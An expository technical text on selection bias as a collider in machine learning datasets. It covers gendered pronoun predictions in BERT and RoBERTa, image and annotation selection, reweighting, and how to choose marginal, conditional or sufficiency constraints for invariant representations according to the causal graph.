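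Selection makes birth date and gender dependent only if the ratio of men's to women's chances of getting a biography changes with birth date. Suppose one in 1,000 men and one in 10,000 women born in 1801 get a biography, and two in 1,000 men and one in 1,000 women born in 1901 do. Women are then 9% of the biographies for the earlier year and 33% for the later one. The odds-ratio formula gives an association of (1 × 1) / (2 × 0.1) = 5 between being born later and being a woman. If women had a tenth of men's chance in both years, they would be 9% of the biographies for each, and birth date would not help predict gender.

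McMilin tested two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which both learned by filling in hidden words. Each test sentence mentions only that somebody existed at a time or in a place, such as that somebody was a teenager in 1953 or will be an adult in Mali, with the pronoun hidden. Real sex ratios at these ages hardly depend on the year or the country. McMilin left out old age because elderly women outnumber elderly men in many places.

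For each year or country, the later of the two papers averages the results from 60 sentences, made from two sentence patterns, five verb forms and six phrases for a stage of life. The years run from 1801 to 2001. The countries are the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's ranking of gender equality. McMilin took the model's five most likely words for the gap and added up the probabilities of the male and female words separately.

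The slopes below come from the earlier paper, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), which used years up to 2011 and 36 sentences for each year or country. It also tested the names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters, with 18 sentences for each forum. Each slope is the change in probability, in percentage points, for one step along the list of years, countries or forums, so slopes can be compared between models but not between lists. The letter r is the correlation coefficient.

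| List | Model | Female pronouns: slope (r) | Male pronouns: slope (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | BERT large | 0.235 (0.826) | −0.016 (−0.116) |
| Years | RoBERTa large | 0.149 (0.759) | −0.055 (−0.290) |
| Countries | BERT large | 0.381 (0.476) | −0.589 (−0.701) |
| Countries | RoBERTa large | 0.277 (0.724) | −0.247 (−0.525) |
| Reddit forums | BERT large | 0.006 (0.049) | 0.016 (0.071) |
| Reddit forums | RoBERTa large | 0.071 (0.335) | −0.074 (−0.300) |

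Female pronouns become more likely with later years and with more equal countries, as expected from the graph. Male pronouns should become correspondingly less likely, and they do for countries, but hardly at all for years. McMilin notes that after 2000 both models become more likely to predict a gendered pronoun of either kind, which would partly hide a fall in the probability of male pronouns.

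To get a rough upper limit on the effect, McMilin also trained BERT further on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies. The slope for years rose to 0.558 for female pronouns and was −0.558 for male ones. The slopes are exact opposites because this version of the model had to choose between male and female, so the two probabilities add up to one. The male slope is therefore not extra evidence.

The later paper compares the base and large versions of both models and finds no obvious trend with size. This result covers only two sizes of two model families from 2018 and 2019, so it is weak evidence about far larger models or models further trained to hold conversations.

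In a further test in the later paper, McMilin took sentences about 60 occupations from an existing test of gender bias, put a year between 1901 and 2016 in front of each, and measured how much the probability of a female pronoun changed between the earliest and latest years. In the sentences about a doctor and a patient, the change was at most 0.7 points when the pronoun referred to a patient described as a man or a woman. When the sentence left the gender open, the change ranged from 1.7 to 41.3 points, depending on the sentence and the model. It was also large when "man" or "woman" described the person the pronoun did not refer to. McMilin suggests treating this sensitivity to dates as a sign that a model should be uncertain.

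### Does selection explain the pronoun result?

McMilin's results are consistent with the selection graph but do not establish it. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* that an independence test shows only that two variables are dependent, whether one causes the other, a hidden variable causes both, or selection depends on both. McMilin measured one association at a time, so the first two explanations remain open.

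Historical fact is one such explanation. Women held few public offices in 1801, so an accurate account of office-holders will use "he" more often for that year. This explanation overlaps with McMilin's, however. Holding office is a common effect of gender and date, so an accurate record of office-holders conditions on a collider even if no editor left anybody out. In that case, the selection took place in society, before anyone wrote the text.

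A common cause would be a more clearly different explanation. When a text was written affects both the dates it mentions and how it uses pronouns. Older English often used "he" for a person of unknown gender, so a model could learn to associate "he" with early dates even if biographies covered men and women equally.

The Reddit test is the closest McMilin comes to a control. RoBERTa's training data included pages that Reddit users had linto, while BERT's did not. The forum names had almost no effect on BERT's pronouns but a clear effect on RoBERTa's, so the association probably came from the training data and not from the wording of the names. This does not show that selection produced the association, because men and women may prefer different topics for reasons unrelated to access, and several of the forums are about sports or video games. McMilin also only conjectures that forum names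 appeared in RoBERTa's data, and asks for more robust tests.

A stronger test would train the same model on two sets of biographies: the original set, and one with equal numbers of men and women for every birth year. If the model still associated "he" with early dates after training on the second set, something other than the choice of subjects would have to be responsible.

Data on more variables can sometimes distinguish selection from a hidden cause. In a four-variable example from Dai and colleagues, the first and fourth variables are independent given the other two, the second and third are independent given the other two, and there are no other independences. Under the standard assumption that independences in the data reflect the graph, only selection involving all four variables produces this pattern. Dai and colleagues also extended such tests to hidden variables in linear models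 and applied them to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. In Canada, China and Germany they found signs of selection on social trust, and they suggest that people who trust others are more willing to fill in questionnaires.

### Photographs and environments

Much of the selection of photographs happens before anyone builds a dataset. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, consider a classifier that tells dogs from cats. People photograph their dogs on walks and their cats on the sofa, although both animals spend time indoors and outdoors. In the paper's graph, the animal and the background both influence the image, and a separate selection variable records whether a photograph enters the dataset. The paper describes selection as all the times somebody chose not to take a picture. Curators then select again, and the paper notes that ImageNet,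 a standard collection of labelled images, contains pictures chosen because they show their class clearly.

They also examined why a network uses the background even when the animal is visible. They took images of handwritten digits and set one pixel in the top row to mark the class, with a different position for each digit. At the start of training, the gradients, which determine how the network changes, were stronger for the rest of the image than for these pixels, but after about 230 steps the pixels dominated. When the pixels no longer indicated the digit, the network did no better than chance.

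Their remedy has three steps:

- They train a model that compresses images into a code and rebuilds images from it, and then train a simple classifier on the code. The assumption is that this classifier will rely on whatever is easiest to learn, which they take to be the nuisance.
- They change each code until the simple classifier is as uncertain as possible, and rebuild an image from the result.
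- They train a new classifier on the rebuilt images, in which the easy signal no longer goes with the label.

Darlow and colleagues report gains of about 76% on digits with coloured backgrounds, 35% on coloured digits and 8% on corrupted photographs of objects. In these benchmarks, however, the experimenters add the colour or corruption according to the class and discard no images. The results support the claim that networks tend to rely on easy signals, but they do not show that selection links animals to backgrounds in real photographs, because a network trained on the same images would behave the same way however the link arose.

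Cho describes an environment as a collider. In photographs taken in a forest, a bird usually sits on a branch near the bottom of the picture, so a bird detector could work well by looking for the branch. That detector would fail indoors, where birds sit on artificial perches or on the floor. In Cho's graph, the image and the label both point to the environment, meaning that a picture with a low branch and the label "bird" probably comes from a forest. Collecting pictures only in a forest therefore conditions on a common effect. Cho admits that this takes "a bit of mental contortion", because it is more natural to think that the forest influences what a picture shows.

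Cho's simplest remedy is to collect as much data as possible without restricting it to any environment, though Cho adds that this is often unrealistic. Whether it would work depends on whether the environment is a common effect or a common cause of what appears in the pictures. Pooling pictures from all environments would remove an association if the environment were a collider, but it creates one if the environment is a common cause. Suppose the environment is a common cause, and birds and low branches each appear in 80% of forest pictures and 20% of indoor pictures, independently within each environment. If we pool equal numbers of both kinds of picture, birds and low branches appear together in 34% of them, compared with 25% if they were independent. A developer therefore needs to know whether people chose the pictures by their content or went to a place and photographed what was there.

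### Annotators who reject examples

In many language datasets, workers write or choose the examples, and their habits act as a selection rule. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model such a rule in *Competency Problems*, assuming that in an ideal dataset no single word gives information about the label. For example, "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, because context such as negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning.

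In their model, a worker draws an example from this ideal distribution. If it contains the word but has a negative label, the worker rejects it with probability r and draws again. Half of the drawn examples that contain the word are positive, and the worker keeps all of these. The other half are negative, and the worker keeps a share 1 − r of them. Among the examples with the word that remain, the probability of a positive label is

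½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5 and 0.91 when r = 0.9. The formula from the previous section gives an odds ratio of 1/(1 − r) between word and label, because only one of the four combinations is less likely to be selected.

Collecting more data from the same workers does not remove the bias, but it makes the bias easier to detect. If workers reject one example in ten, the probability of the label given the word is 0.526. After 100 occurrences of the word, the z-score is about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. After 10,000 occurrences, it is about 5.3. Gardner and colleagues use this test to look for words whose association with a label is too strong to be due to chance.

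Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words for association with the labels in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Even after a strict correction for the number of tests, a very large number of words were significantly associated with a label. Some were as ordinary as "for" and "to", which go with the neutral label. The associations also influenced a model trained on the dataset. When the model was given a single word as input, its probability for a class was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that class than for weakly associated ones.

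Gardner and colleagues offer the rule as an approximation to the outcome of human bias, not as a description of how people actually write examples. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the same associations also arise in other ways. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will be associated with positive reviews because of a confounder, without any worker rejecting examples. An association can appear even without bias. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and a tenth of all reviews negate their adjective, as in "wasn't delicious". A positive adjective then appears in a positive review 90% of the time. The adjective would give no information about the review's sentiment only if people negated exactly half of their adjectives.

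Eisenstein therefore distinguishes words that affect the label from words that are only correlated with it. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in a review doesn't change its sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" usually does. Word counts can't reveal this difference, so identifying a harmful association requires knowledge of the task.

### When selected data are enough

A model trained on selected data estimates P(Y | X, S = 1), but its users usually want P(Y | X). As McMilin reports, Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved in 2014 that P(Y | X) can be recovered from selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of S given X in the selection graph, in which case the two probabilities are equal.

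To see why recovery fails otherwise, suppose that half of the selected cases with a certain input have Y = 1. If selection ignored the label, the true probability of Y = 1 for that input is 0.5. If cases with Y = 1 were three times as likely to be selected, it is 0.25. The dataset would look the same either way, so collecting more data by the same process would not reveal the true probability.

The photographs and the pronouns differ on this condition. Suppose people decide whether to take a picture based on what is in view, and the picture shows all of it clearly. The image then contains everything that influenced selection, so S gives no further information about the label. A picture of a cow on a beach shows a cow whether or not it enters the dataset. Selection makes the animal and the background dependent, but it does not distort P(Y | X) for any image that could have been selected. The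 network still makes errors because it learns the easy signal and few training pictures contradict it.

In McMilin's sentences, the input leaves the gender open, so selection changes P(Y | X) itself. A model that learned the selected probabilities perfectly would still favour "he" for 1801, so better training on the same text would not help. This fits the doctor and patient result, where the date stopped mattering once the sentence settled the patient's gender. A blurred photograph is an intermediate case because it only partly identifies the animal. If the animal is hard to make out, the prediction depends on the background, and the selected data give the wrong probability for the animal.

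### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

If we know each case's probability of selection, inverse probability weighting can undo the bias. Suppose there are 500 cows and 500 camels, with half of each on grass and half on sand. Photographers photograph 80% of the cows on grass and camels on sand, but only 20% of the cows on sand and camels on grass.

| | Animals | Chance of a photograph | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
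|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 250 | 0.8 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Cow on sand | 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Camel on grass | 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Camel on sand | 250 | 0.8 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the photographs, 80% of the animals on grass are cows. Weighting lowers this to 50%, the same as in the world. It also makes estimates less precise, because 100 pictures now carry half of the total weight. An average estimated from the 500 weighted photographs is only about as precise as one from 320 unweighted photographs.

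The weights must also come from the right model of selection. In this example, photographers take half of the cows, half of the camels, half of the animals on grass and half of those on sand. An analyst whose selection model had separate terms for animal and background but no interaction would give every photograph a weight of 2, which corrects nothing. If nobody had ever photographed a camel on grass, no weighting could add that combination to the data.

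Griffith and colleagues stress that researchers cannot use the selected data to confirm that the selection model is right or that every case had some chance of selection. UK Biobank has records on people who did not take a test, so researchers can estimate each participant's chance of taking one. But they lack data on important influences on testing, such as symptoms, and do not know which untested people were infected. When data exist only on the selected cases, Griffith and colleagues recommend trying many selection rules to see whether any plausible one could explain the result, as they did for smoking.

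For text, the selection probabilities are even harder to find, because they concern biographies that nobody wrote. McMilin considers reweighting the models' predictions with outside data on access to resources, but concludes that, for sentences that leave gender open, only a weight of zero would make gender independent of date again. In practice, this means ignoring the model's prediction and using something else, such as a gender-neutral pronoun.

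### Results from 2026

In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) study the average effect of a treatment in a whole population, using data from a selected part of it. They prove that the effect can be recovered if and only if any two candidate explanations that imply different effects also imply different selected data. The example with true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 violates this condition, but additional assumptions about the shape of the distributions can restore it.

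If every case has at least a 10% chance of selection, two candidate distributions can produce the same selected data only if the ratio of their densities always stays within a factor of ten of some constant. For two normal distributions with the same variance and different means, this ratio grows without limit in one tail, so no such selection rule can make their selected data identical.

Qiu and colleagues tested their estimators on American health records. They kept the real data on diabetes and body mass index but generated the outcome themselves so they knew the true effect. Selection left about 2,500 of 10,000 people. Their estimators reduced the bias substantially but did not remove it. One baseline uses inverse probability weighting, but it weights people by their chance of receiving the treatment and ignores selection, so the experiment does not compare their method with the weighting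 shown above. Their assumptions are also hard to carry over to machine learning, since no simple family of distributions describes photographs or text.

A different approach is to ask only about the selected cases, which avoids bias under some kinds of selection. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, find that selection after a treatment does not by itself bias the estimated effect within the sample. But selection does cause bias in their main example, police records of stops. The race an officer perceives and unrecorded factors both influence whether the officer makes a stop, and the unrecorded factors also influence whether the officer uses force. Estimates from these records of how perceived race affects the use of force are therefore biased, even for the people stopped.

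Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, give an algorithm for such questions when the causal graph is not fully known. It starts from a summary of all the graphs that fit the independences in the data. It returns a formula for the effect that is valid in all of these graphs, and reports failure only if the effect cannot be determined in at least one of them. The formula applies to the selected population, so applying a classifier trained on selected photographs to unselected ones also requires outside data or further assumptions.

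## Which independence a representation should satisfy under each causal graph

Instead of reweighting the training data, developers can add a penalty to the training objective that raises the loss when the representation carries information about the nuisance. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that the many proposed penalties often contradict one another, and that none consistently beats ordinary training on benchmarks with realistic changes in the data. This is partly because each penalty suits only some causal graphs, which can be identified with the d-separation rule.

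### Three constraints

Most of the penalties enforce one of three independences:

- The marginal constraint makes R independent of Z. Pictures taken on grass and pictures taken on sand then have the same distribution of representations.
- The conditional constraint makes R independent of Z given Y. Cows on grass then look the same to the final layer, on average, as cows on sand, and likewise for camels.
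- The sufficiency constraint makes Y independent of the environment E given R. A given representation then means "cow" with the same probability in every source of data.

A common way to enforce the marginal constraint is to penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a large family. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. A developer adds to the loss some multiple, λ, of the MMD between the representations of pictures on grass and those of pictures on sand. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) serve the same purpose by training a second network to predict a picture's source from R, while training the main network to produce representations that make the prediction fail. Conditional MMD and conditional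 DANN (CDANN) apply these methods separately within each label.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which targets the sufficiency constraint. It learns a representation for which a single final predictor is optimal in every environment. This condition is slightly weaker than sufficiency, because it requires only the best predictor, not the whole distribution of labels given the representation, to be the same across environments.

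The marginal and conditional constraints can't both hold for a useful representation if label and nuisance are associated. Suppose half of the pictures show grass and half show sand, and cows appear in 80% of the grass pictures and 20% of the sand pictures. A representation that consists only of the correct animal label satisfies the conditional constraint, because it is the same for every cow on either background. It violates the marginal constraint, because its value is "cow" four times as often on grass as on sand. A classifier that satisfies the marginal constraint must predict "cow" equally often on both backgrounds, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

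More generally, if the conditional constraint holds and there are two labels, the distribution of R on each background is a mixture of the same two distributions, one for cows and one for camels, in proportions that differ between grass and sand. These mixtures can be equal only if the cow and camel distributions are equal, and then R gives no information about the animal.

### When the core features influence the label

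A representation that relies only on the core features F inherits every independence that F satisfies. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this to choose the penalty. They assume that F contains all the direct causes of the label Y, and that F and the nuisance Z together produce the input. They prove that a predictor can have the same average loss under every association between Y and Z only if it satisfies the independences that F satisfies. The output of a predictor that breaks one of them must depend on Z as well as F. Two datasets can agree on F and Y but differ in how Z is associated with Y, and such a predictor will do worse on one of them.

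To find the right constraint, we therefore check whether F is d-separated from Z. The path F → X ← Z is blocked because the input X is a collider and the constraints compare whole populations of inputs without conditioning on X. The answer depends on the other paths, which run through the label.

Suppose first that a hidden common cause U links the label Y and the nuisance Z, so the path is F → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider, so without conditioning the path is blocked, F is independent of Z, and the marginal constraint is right. Conditioning on Y opens the path, so a conditional penalty penalizes the network for using the features it should use.

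Suppose a product review gets a "helpful" vote if it is detailed or about a book. Half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. All book reviews are upbeat, and no others are. Detail is then independent of tone across all reviews. Among the helpful ones, however, only half of the upbeat reviews are detailed, while all of the others are, because a review that isn't about a book must be detailed to get a vote. As in the two-coin example, conditioning on the vote makes detail and tone dependent, so a representation that recorded detail perfectly would violate the conditional constraint.

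If the label Y and the nuisance Z both influence which cases enter the dataset, the choice reverses, and the representation should be independent of Z given Y. The path is F → Y → S ← Z. Every case in the data has S = 1, so the path is open and F depends on Z. Conditioning on Y closes it, because Y is the middle of a chain. Suppose F and Z are fair coins, Y agrees with F in 90% of cases, and the dataset keeps every case in which Y equals Z and a quarter of the rest. In the data, F = 1 in 74% of the cases with Z = 1 and in 26% of those with Z = 0. Among cases with Y = 1, F = 1 in 90% of cases for either value of Z.

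The label can also influence the nuisance directly, as in F → Y → Z. Waterbirds, a standard test set, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds chosen according to the kind of bird. Y is again the middle of a chain, so the conditional constraint is right.

If confounding and selection occur together, neither marginal independence nor independence conditional on Y is the right constraint. Conditioning on Y closes the selection path, which is otherwise open, but opens the path through the hidden common cause.

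### When the label causes the input

In the cow photographs, the arrow runs from the label to the core features instead (Y → F), because the kind of animal determines its shape. The label can't be a collider on a path that leaves F through Y, because the arrow between them points away from Y. The path is F ← Y ← U → Z under confounding, F ← Y → S ← Z under selection, and F ← Y → Z if the label influences the nuisance. Conditioning on Y blocks all three paths, so the conditional constraint is right in every case.

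| Path between core features and nuisance | Position of Y on the path | R independent of Z | R independent of Z given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| F → Y ← U → Z | collider | right | wrong |
| F → Y → S ← Z | chain | wrong | right |
| F → Y → Z | chain | wrong | right |
| F ← Y ← U → Z | chain | wrong | right |
| F ← Y → S ← Z | fork | wrong | right |
| F ← Y → Z | fork | wrong | right |

If nothing links Y and Z, the only path between them runs through the input and is blocked there, so both constraints hold. Digit rotation is an example, if each environment rotates all its digits by the same angle regardless of class.

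The direction of the arrow between label and picture is not always obvious. It runs from label to picture if the label records what the animal was, and from picture to label if it records what an annotator thought on seeing the picture. The direction matters only under confounding, where it determines whether the representation should satisfy the marginal or the conditional independence constraint.

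### Where the sufficiency constraint fits

The sufficiency constraint instead concerns the label and the environment. It holds for F if the environment influences the label only by changing the mix of core features, because conditioning on F then blocks the chain E → F → Y. Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting a disease from many medical tests, some of which reflect its causes and some its effects. Hospitals differ in their patients, but the same causes lead to the disease with the same probability everywhere, so a predictor that uses only the causes carries over to other hospitals.

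If a hidden cause that differs between environments acts on the label directly, the label can depend on the environment even when F is known. For example, book and electronics reviews may have different readers, who give "helpful" votes to the same text at different rates. There may then be no single predictor that is best for both, and IRM has no invariant predictor to find unless the effects of F and the hidden cause combine in a simple way, such as by addition.

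The constraint also usually fails if the label causes the input. Suppose 90% of cows and 10% of camels have a cow-like shape in every country. An animal with that shape is a cow 90% of the time in a country where half of the animals are cows, but only half of the time where a tenth are. The probability of the label given the features therefore changes between the countries, even though the features are equally reliable in both.

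Weighting each environment to a common label frequency fixes this. Wang and Veitch prove that IRM with these weights is a valid relaxation of the invariance they want in this graph, and that IRM without the weights generally isn't. They add that people who use IRM already equalise label frequencies routinely, often without reporting it. In their view, doing so changes the assumed causal graph and is not just a harmless training trick. In a simplified version of the coloured digits dataset that made IRM well known, letting label frequencies differ between environments made IRM fail.

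Wang and Veitch also match each constraint to a graph when the developer knows only the environment and not the nuisance. A representation unaffected by the nuisance is independent of E given Y if the label causes the input, independent of E if a hidden cause acts on the label, and sufficient in the sense above if E works only through F. They use this to explain why conditional methods consistently beat marginal ones in an earlier comparison by other researchers, where the label causes the input in most of the benchmark tasks.

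### Counterfactual invariance and the three parts of the input

All these penalties are meant to produce predictions that would stay the same if the nuisance were different. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if changing Z alone never changes its output. That is, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z and everything else left alone. For example, such a predictor of review sentiment would give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

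Nobody observes the same review written under two different values of Z, so the definition can't serve as a training objective. Veitch and colleagues look for consequences that ordinary data can reveal. Listing every property of a text and its causes would be hopeless, so they split the input into only three parts, according to how each relates to Y and Z:

- a part that the nuisance doesn't influence, which plays the role of F here;
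- a part that the nuisance may influence but that has no causal link to the label;
- a part with causal links to both.

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the first part. The second part is useless in principle, but a trained model will still rely on it because it is a proxy for Z, which is associated with Y through confounding or selection.

The input acts as a collider through the part linked to both Y and Z. In a movie review, the actor's name depends on the genre, and what the name implies about the verdict may also depend on the genre. If Adam Sandler appears in good comedies and in bad films of other kinds, then among reviews that mention him, genre predicts the rating, even if genre and rating are unrelated overall.

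Theorem 3.2 of the paper gives the constraint that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy:

- If the label causes the input, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.
- If the input causes the label and there is no selection, f(X) is independent of Z.
- If the input causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

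"Purely spurious" means that the unaffected part and Z together contain all the information the input has about the label. This condition excludes a path that the simple selection graph leaves out. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and readers may find longer reviews more helpful. In that case the path is F → Y ← length ← Z. The label Y is a collider on this path, so conditioning on Y opens it.

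Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor on new data if only the strength of the association between Y and Z changes. The causal relations and the frequency of each label must stay the same. If the input causes the label under confounding, they must also assume that the hidden cause adds to the effect of the features instead of modifying it.

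The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor, though. Their counterexample is an input that equals 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. This input depends on Z, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and give a constant answer. But an input of 1 means that Y = 1 in any environment. If Y and Z are independent fair coins, using the input predicts Y correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the constant.

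### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT with the marginal penalty, the conditional penalty or neither, at many strengths. In their first test, the label was whether an Amazon clothing review gave a high score, and the nuisance was a meaningless suffix attached to common words such as "the". They sampled the reviews so that suffix and score agreed in only 30% of cases. Here the label causes the text, and swapping the suffix gives a true counterfactual. The swap changed the predicted label for as few as 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Both penalties achieved these rates with little effect on accuracy on the original data. But a marginal penalty strong enough to also lower the conditional MMD made accuracy very low, which fits the argument above that a useful representation can't satisfy both constraints.

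They then took sentiment as the nuisance and built a dataset for each direction of the arrow between text and label. In one, the model predicts whether readers found a review helpful, which they decide from the text. In the other, it predicts whether the product has a "Clothing" tag, which influences what people write. To test the models, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both datasets, while the marginal penalty made the clothing models more sensitive than those trained without a penalty.

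Accuracy on new data followed the same pattern. The label agreed with the sentiment 30% of the time in the training data. On test data where they agreed 80% of the time, the helpfulness model with no penalty was less accurate than a coin toss. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set, because they no longer used the spurious correlation.

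The researchers created the association between label and sentiment artificially in both datasets. They set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to imitate confounding, and dropped reviews to imitate selection. The experiments therefore show that the matching penalty works when the graph is known, but not how often a developer would know it.

A further test used an association that was already in the data. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a second sentence with a word such as "not" is much more likely to have the label "contradiction". Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on the plain model. When the conditional penalty was too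 strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which satisfies any of these independences.

### The same constraints as criteria of fairness

The nuisance can also be a protected attribute such as sex or race. Veitch and colleagues note that the constraints then match existing criteria from algorithmic fairness. The marginal constraint is demographic parity, which would require a bank's model to approve the same share of applicants in each group. The conditional constraint is equalized odds, which would require equal approval rates across groups among people who will repay, and also among people who won't. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, meaning that the decision on a person would have been the same had their group been different.

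If repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for the same reason as in the cows and camels example above. By Theorem 3.2, counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on how the data arose. One could therefore treat counterfactual fairness as the basic aim and use the causal graph to choose the measurable criterion. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether this would be ethically sound. The graph describes how the labels arose but does not show whether they were just.

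### Why no single constraint works for every dataset

Kaur and colleagues extend the analysis to several nuisances, each of which may have its own link to the label. Their Proposition 3.1 lists the independences that F satisfies when F causes Y. For a nuisance linked to the label, these are the independences in the first three rows of the table of paths above. For an unlinked nuisance, both constraints hold.

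No fixed constraint works for every dataset, because no independence is on the list for every kind of link between nuisance and label. Whatever constraint an algorithm uses, even with only one nuisance, we can change the link between that nuisance and the label so that F violates the constraint and satisfies a different one. A predictor that obeys the old constraint but not the new one will then have a higher loss under some association between label and nuisance.

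This result covers only graphs in which F causes Y. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues repeat the derivation with the label causing the features, and find that independence given Y is valid for every kind of link. A developer who is sure that the label causes the features can therefore use that one constraint whatever the kind of link.

If the environment E is associated with the core features, for instance because more women go to one hospital than to another, only the constraints that also condition on E remain valid. On a dataset of photographed toys, where lighting was correlated with toy category and each environment contained different toys, conditioning on both Y and E gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for conditioning on Y alone. On coloured digits, where all environments contain the same kinds of digit, the difference was under one percentage point.

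### Coloured and rotated digits

Kaur and colleagues turn their proposition into a training method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). A user states how each nuisance relates to the label, and the method looks up the valid independences and adds an MMD penalty for each.

The experiment uses handwritten digits in two classes. Colour depends on the label, matching it for 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Rotation does not depend on the label and is 15° or 60° in training and 90° in the test. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no classifier that ignores colour can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test environment.

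| Method | Constraint | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | none | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | Y independent of E given R | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| MMD | R independent of E | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| Conditional MMD | R independent of E given Y | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| CACM | chosen for each nuisance | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

When only rotation shifts, all the constraints perform about equally well. When colour shifts, ordinary training does much worse than chance because colour is now associated with the wrong class, while the adaptive method comes within five percentage points of the highest achievable accuracy. When both shift, the adaptive method reaches 54.1%, the highest of the 16 methods compared but only slightly better than chance.

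The comparison is not quite even, because on the digits CACM received the colour of every training image, while the other methods received only the environment. This probably explains why conditional MMD, which compares environments rather than colours, gains nothing on colour. When Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods the nuisance on an artificial dataset, by using its values as the environments, the best of them reached 75.0% and CACM reached 89.3%. All methods were also tuned on data that resembled the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown environment wouldn't have.

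The results on Waterbirds suggest that performance depends on more than the choice of constraint. The other methods had the same information as CACM. Conditional MMD, which is designed to enforce the same independence as CACM, reached 77.0% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 84.5% for CACM and 66.0% for ordinary training. DANN, which uses the marginal constraint that this graph rules out, reached 78.5%.

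A wrong constraint may still be better than none. In the experiment with the toys and the lighting, the marginal constraint at a well-chosen strength gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for ordinary training and 85.4% for the correct constraint. But when the researchers increased the weight on a penalty that did not condition on the label, accuracy fell below 40%, while the correct penalty gave stable results at every weight they tried.

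### Where the graph comes from

Choosing the right independence requires knowing the graph. A test of independence can show whether a nuisance is linked to the label, but usually not how. Kaur and colleagues describe one case in which data alone are enough to tell. Every nuisance must be recorded, those linked to the label must all be linked in the same way, and the environment must be unrelated to the core features. The link then comes from selection if Y is independent of E given the nuisance. If Y isn't, but X is independent of E given the nuisance and Y, the label influences the nuisance. Otherwise, the link comes from confounding. If the environment and the core features are associated, these explanations can't be told apart without outside knowledge.

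Kaur and colleagues reply that people often know how a dataset came about. In a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, they classify the region as confounded, because images of certain kinds of land use were easier to collect in some regions. Differences in staining between hospitals are unrelated to whether a tissue slide contains a tumour. Online comments that mention certain groups tend to be labelled "toxic", which Kaur and colleagues also treat as confounding.

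The last classification depends on a judgement about how the comments were collected. If moderators had collected only comments that users reported, and users were quicker to report comments about certain groups, the link would come from selection. Assuming that a comment's wording causes its label, the right penalty would then be conditional instead of marginal, even though the dataset might look the same.

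Some methods, such as data augmentation, don't require choosing an independence to match the causal graph. Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of each input, such as brighter and darker versions of a photograph. Wang and Veitch prove that if the alterations cover every value of the nuisance and change nothing else, forcing the model to treat all copies alike yields the best invariant predictor under any of their graphs. In practice, developers can rarely list all the alterations, and some alterations also change the correct label, as recolouring a bird may do if it makes the bird look like another species.

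### Independence does not guarantee invariance

Even with the right causal graph, a representation that satisfies the independence constraint can still respond to the nuisance. Theorem 3.2 proves only that invariance implies independence, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The converse can fail because independence is a property of a population, while invariance must hold for each input.

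Suppose that on every background, half of the cows are brown and half are white, and that a feature of the network is active only for brown cows on grass and white cows on sand. The feature is active for half of the cows on each background, so it is independent of the background given the label. But moving any cow from grass to sand would change whether the feature is active.

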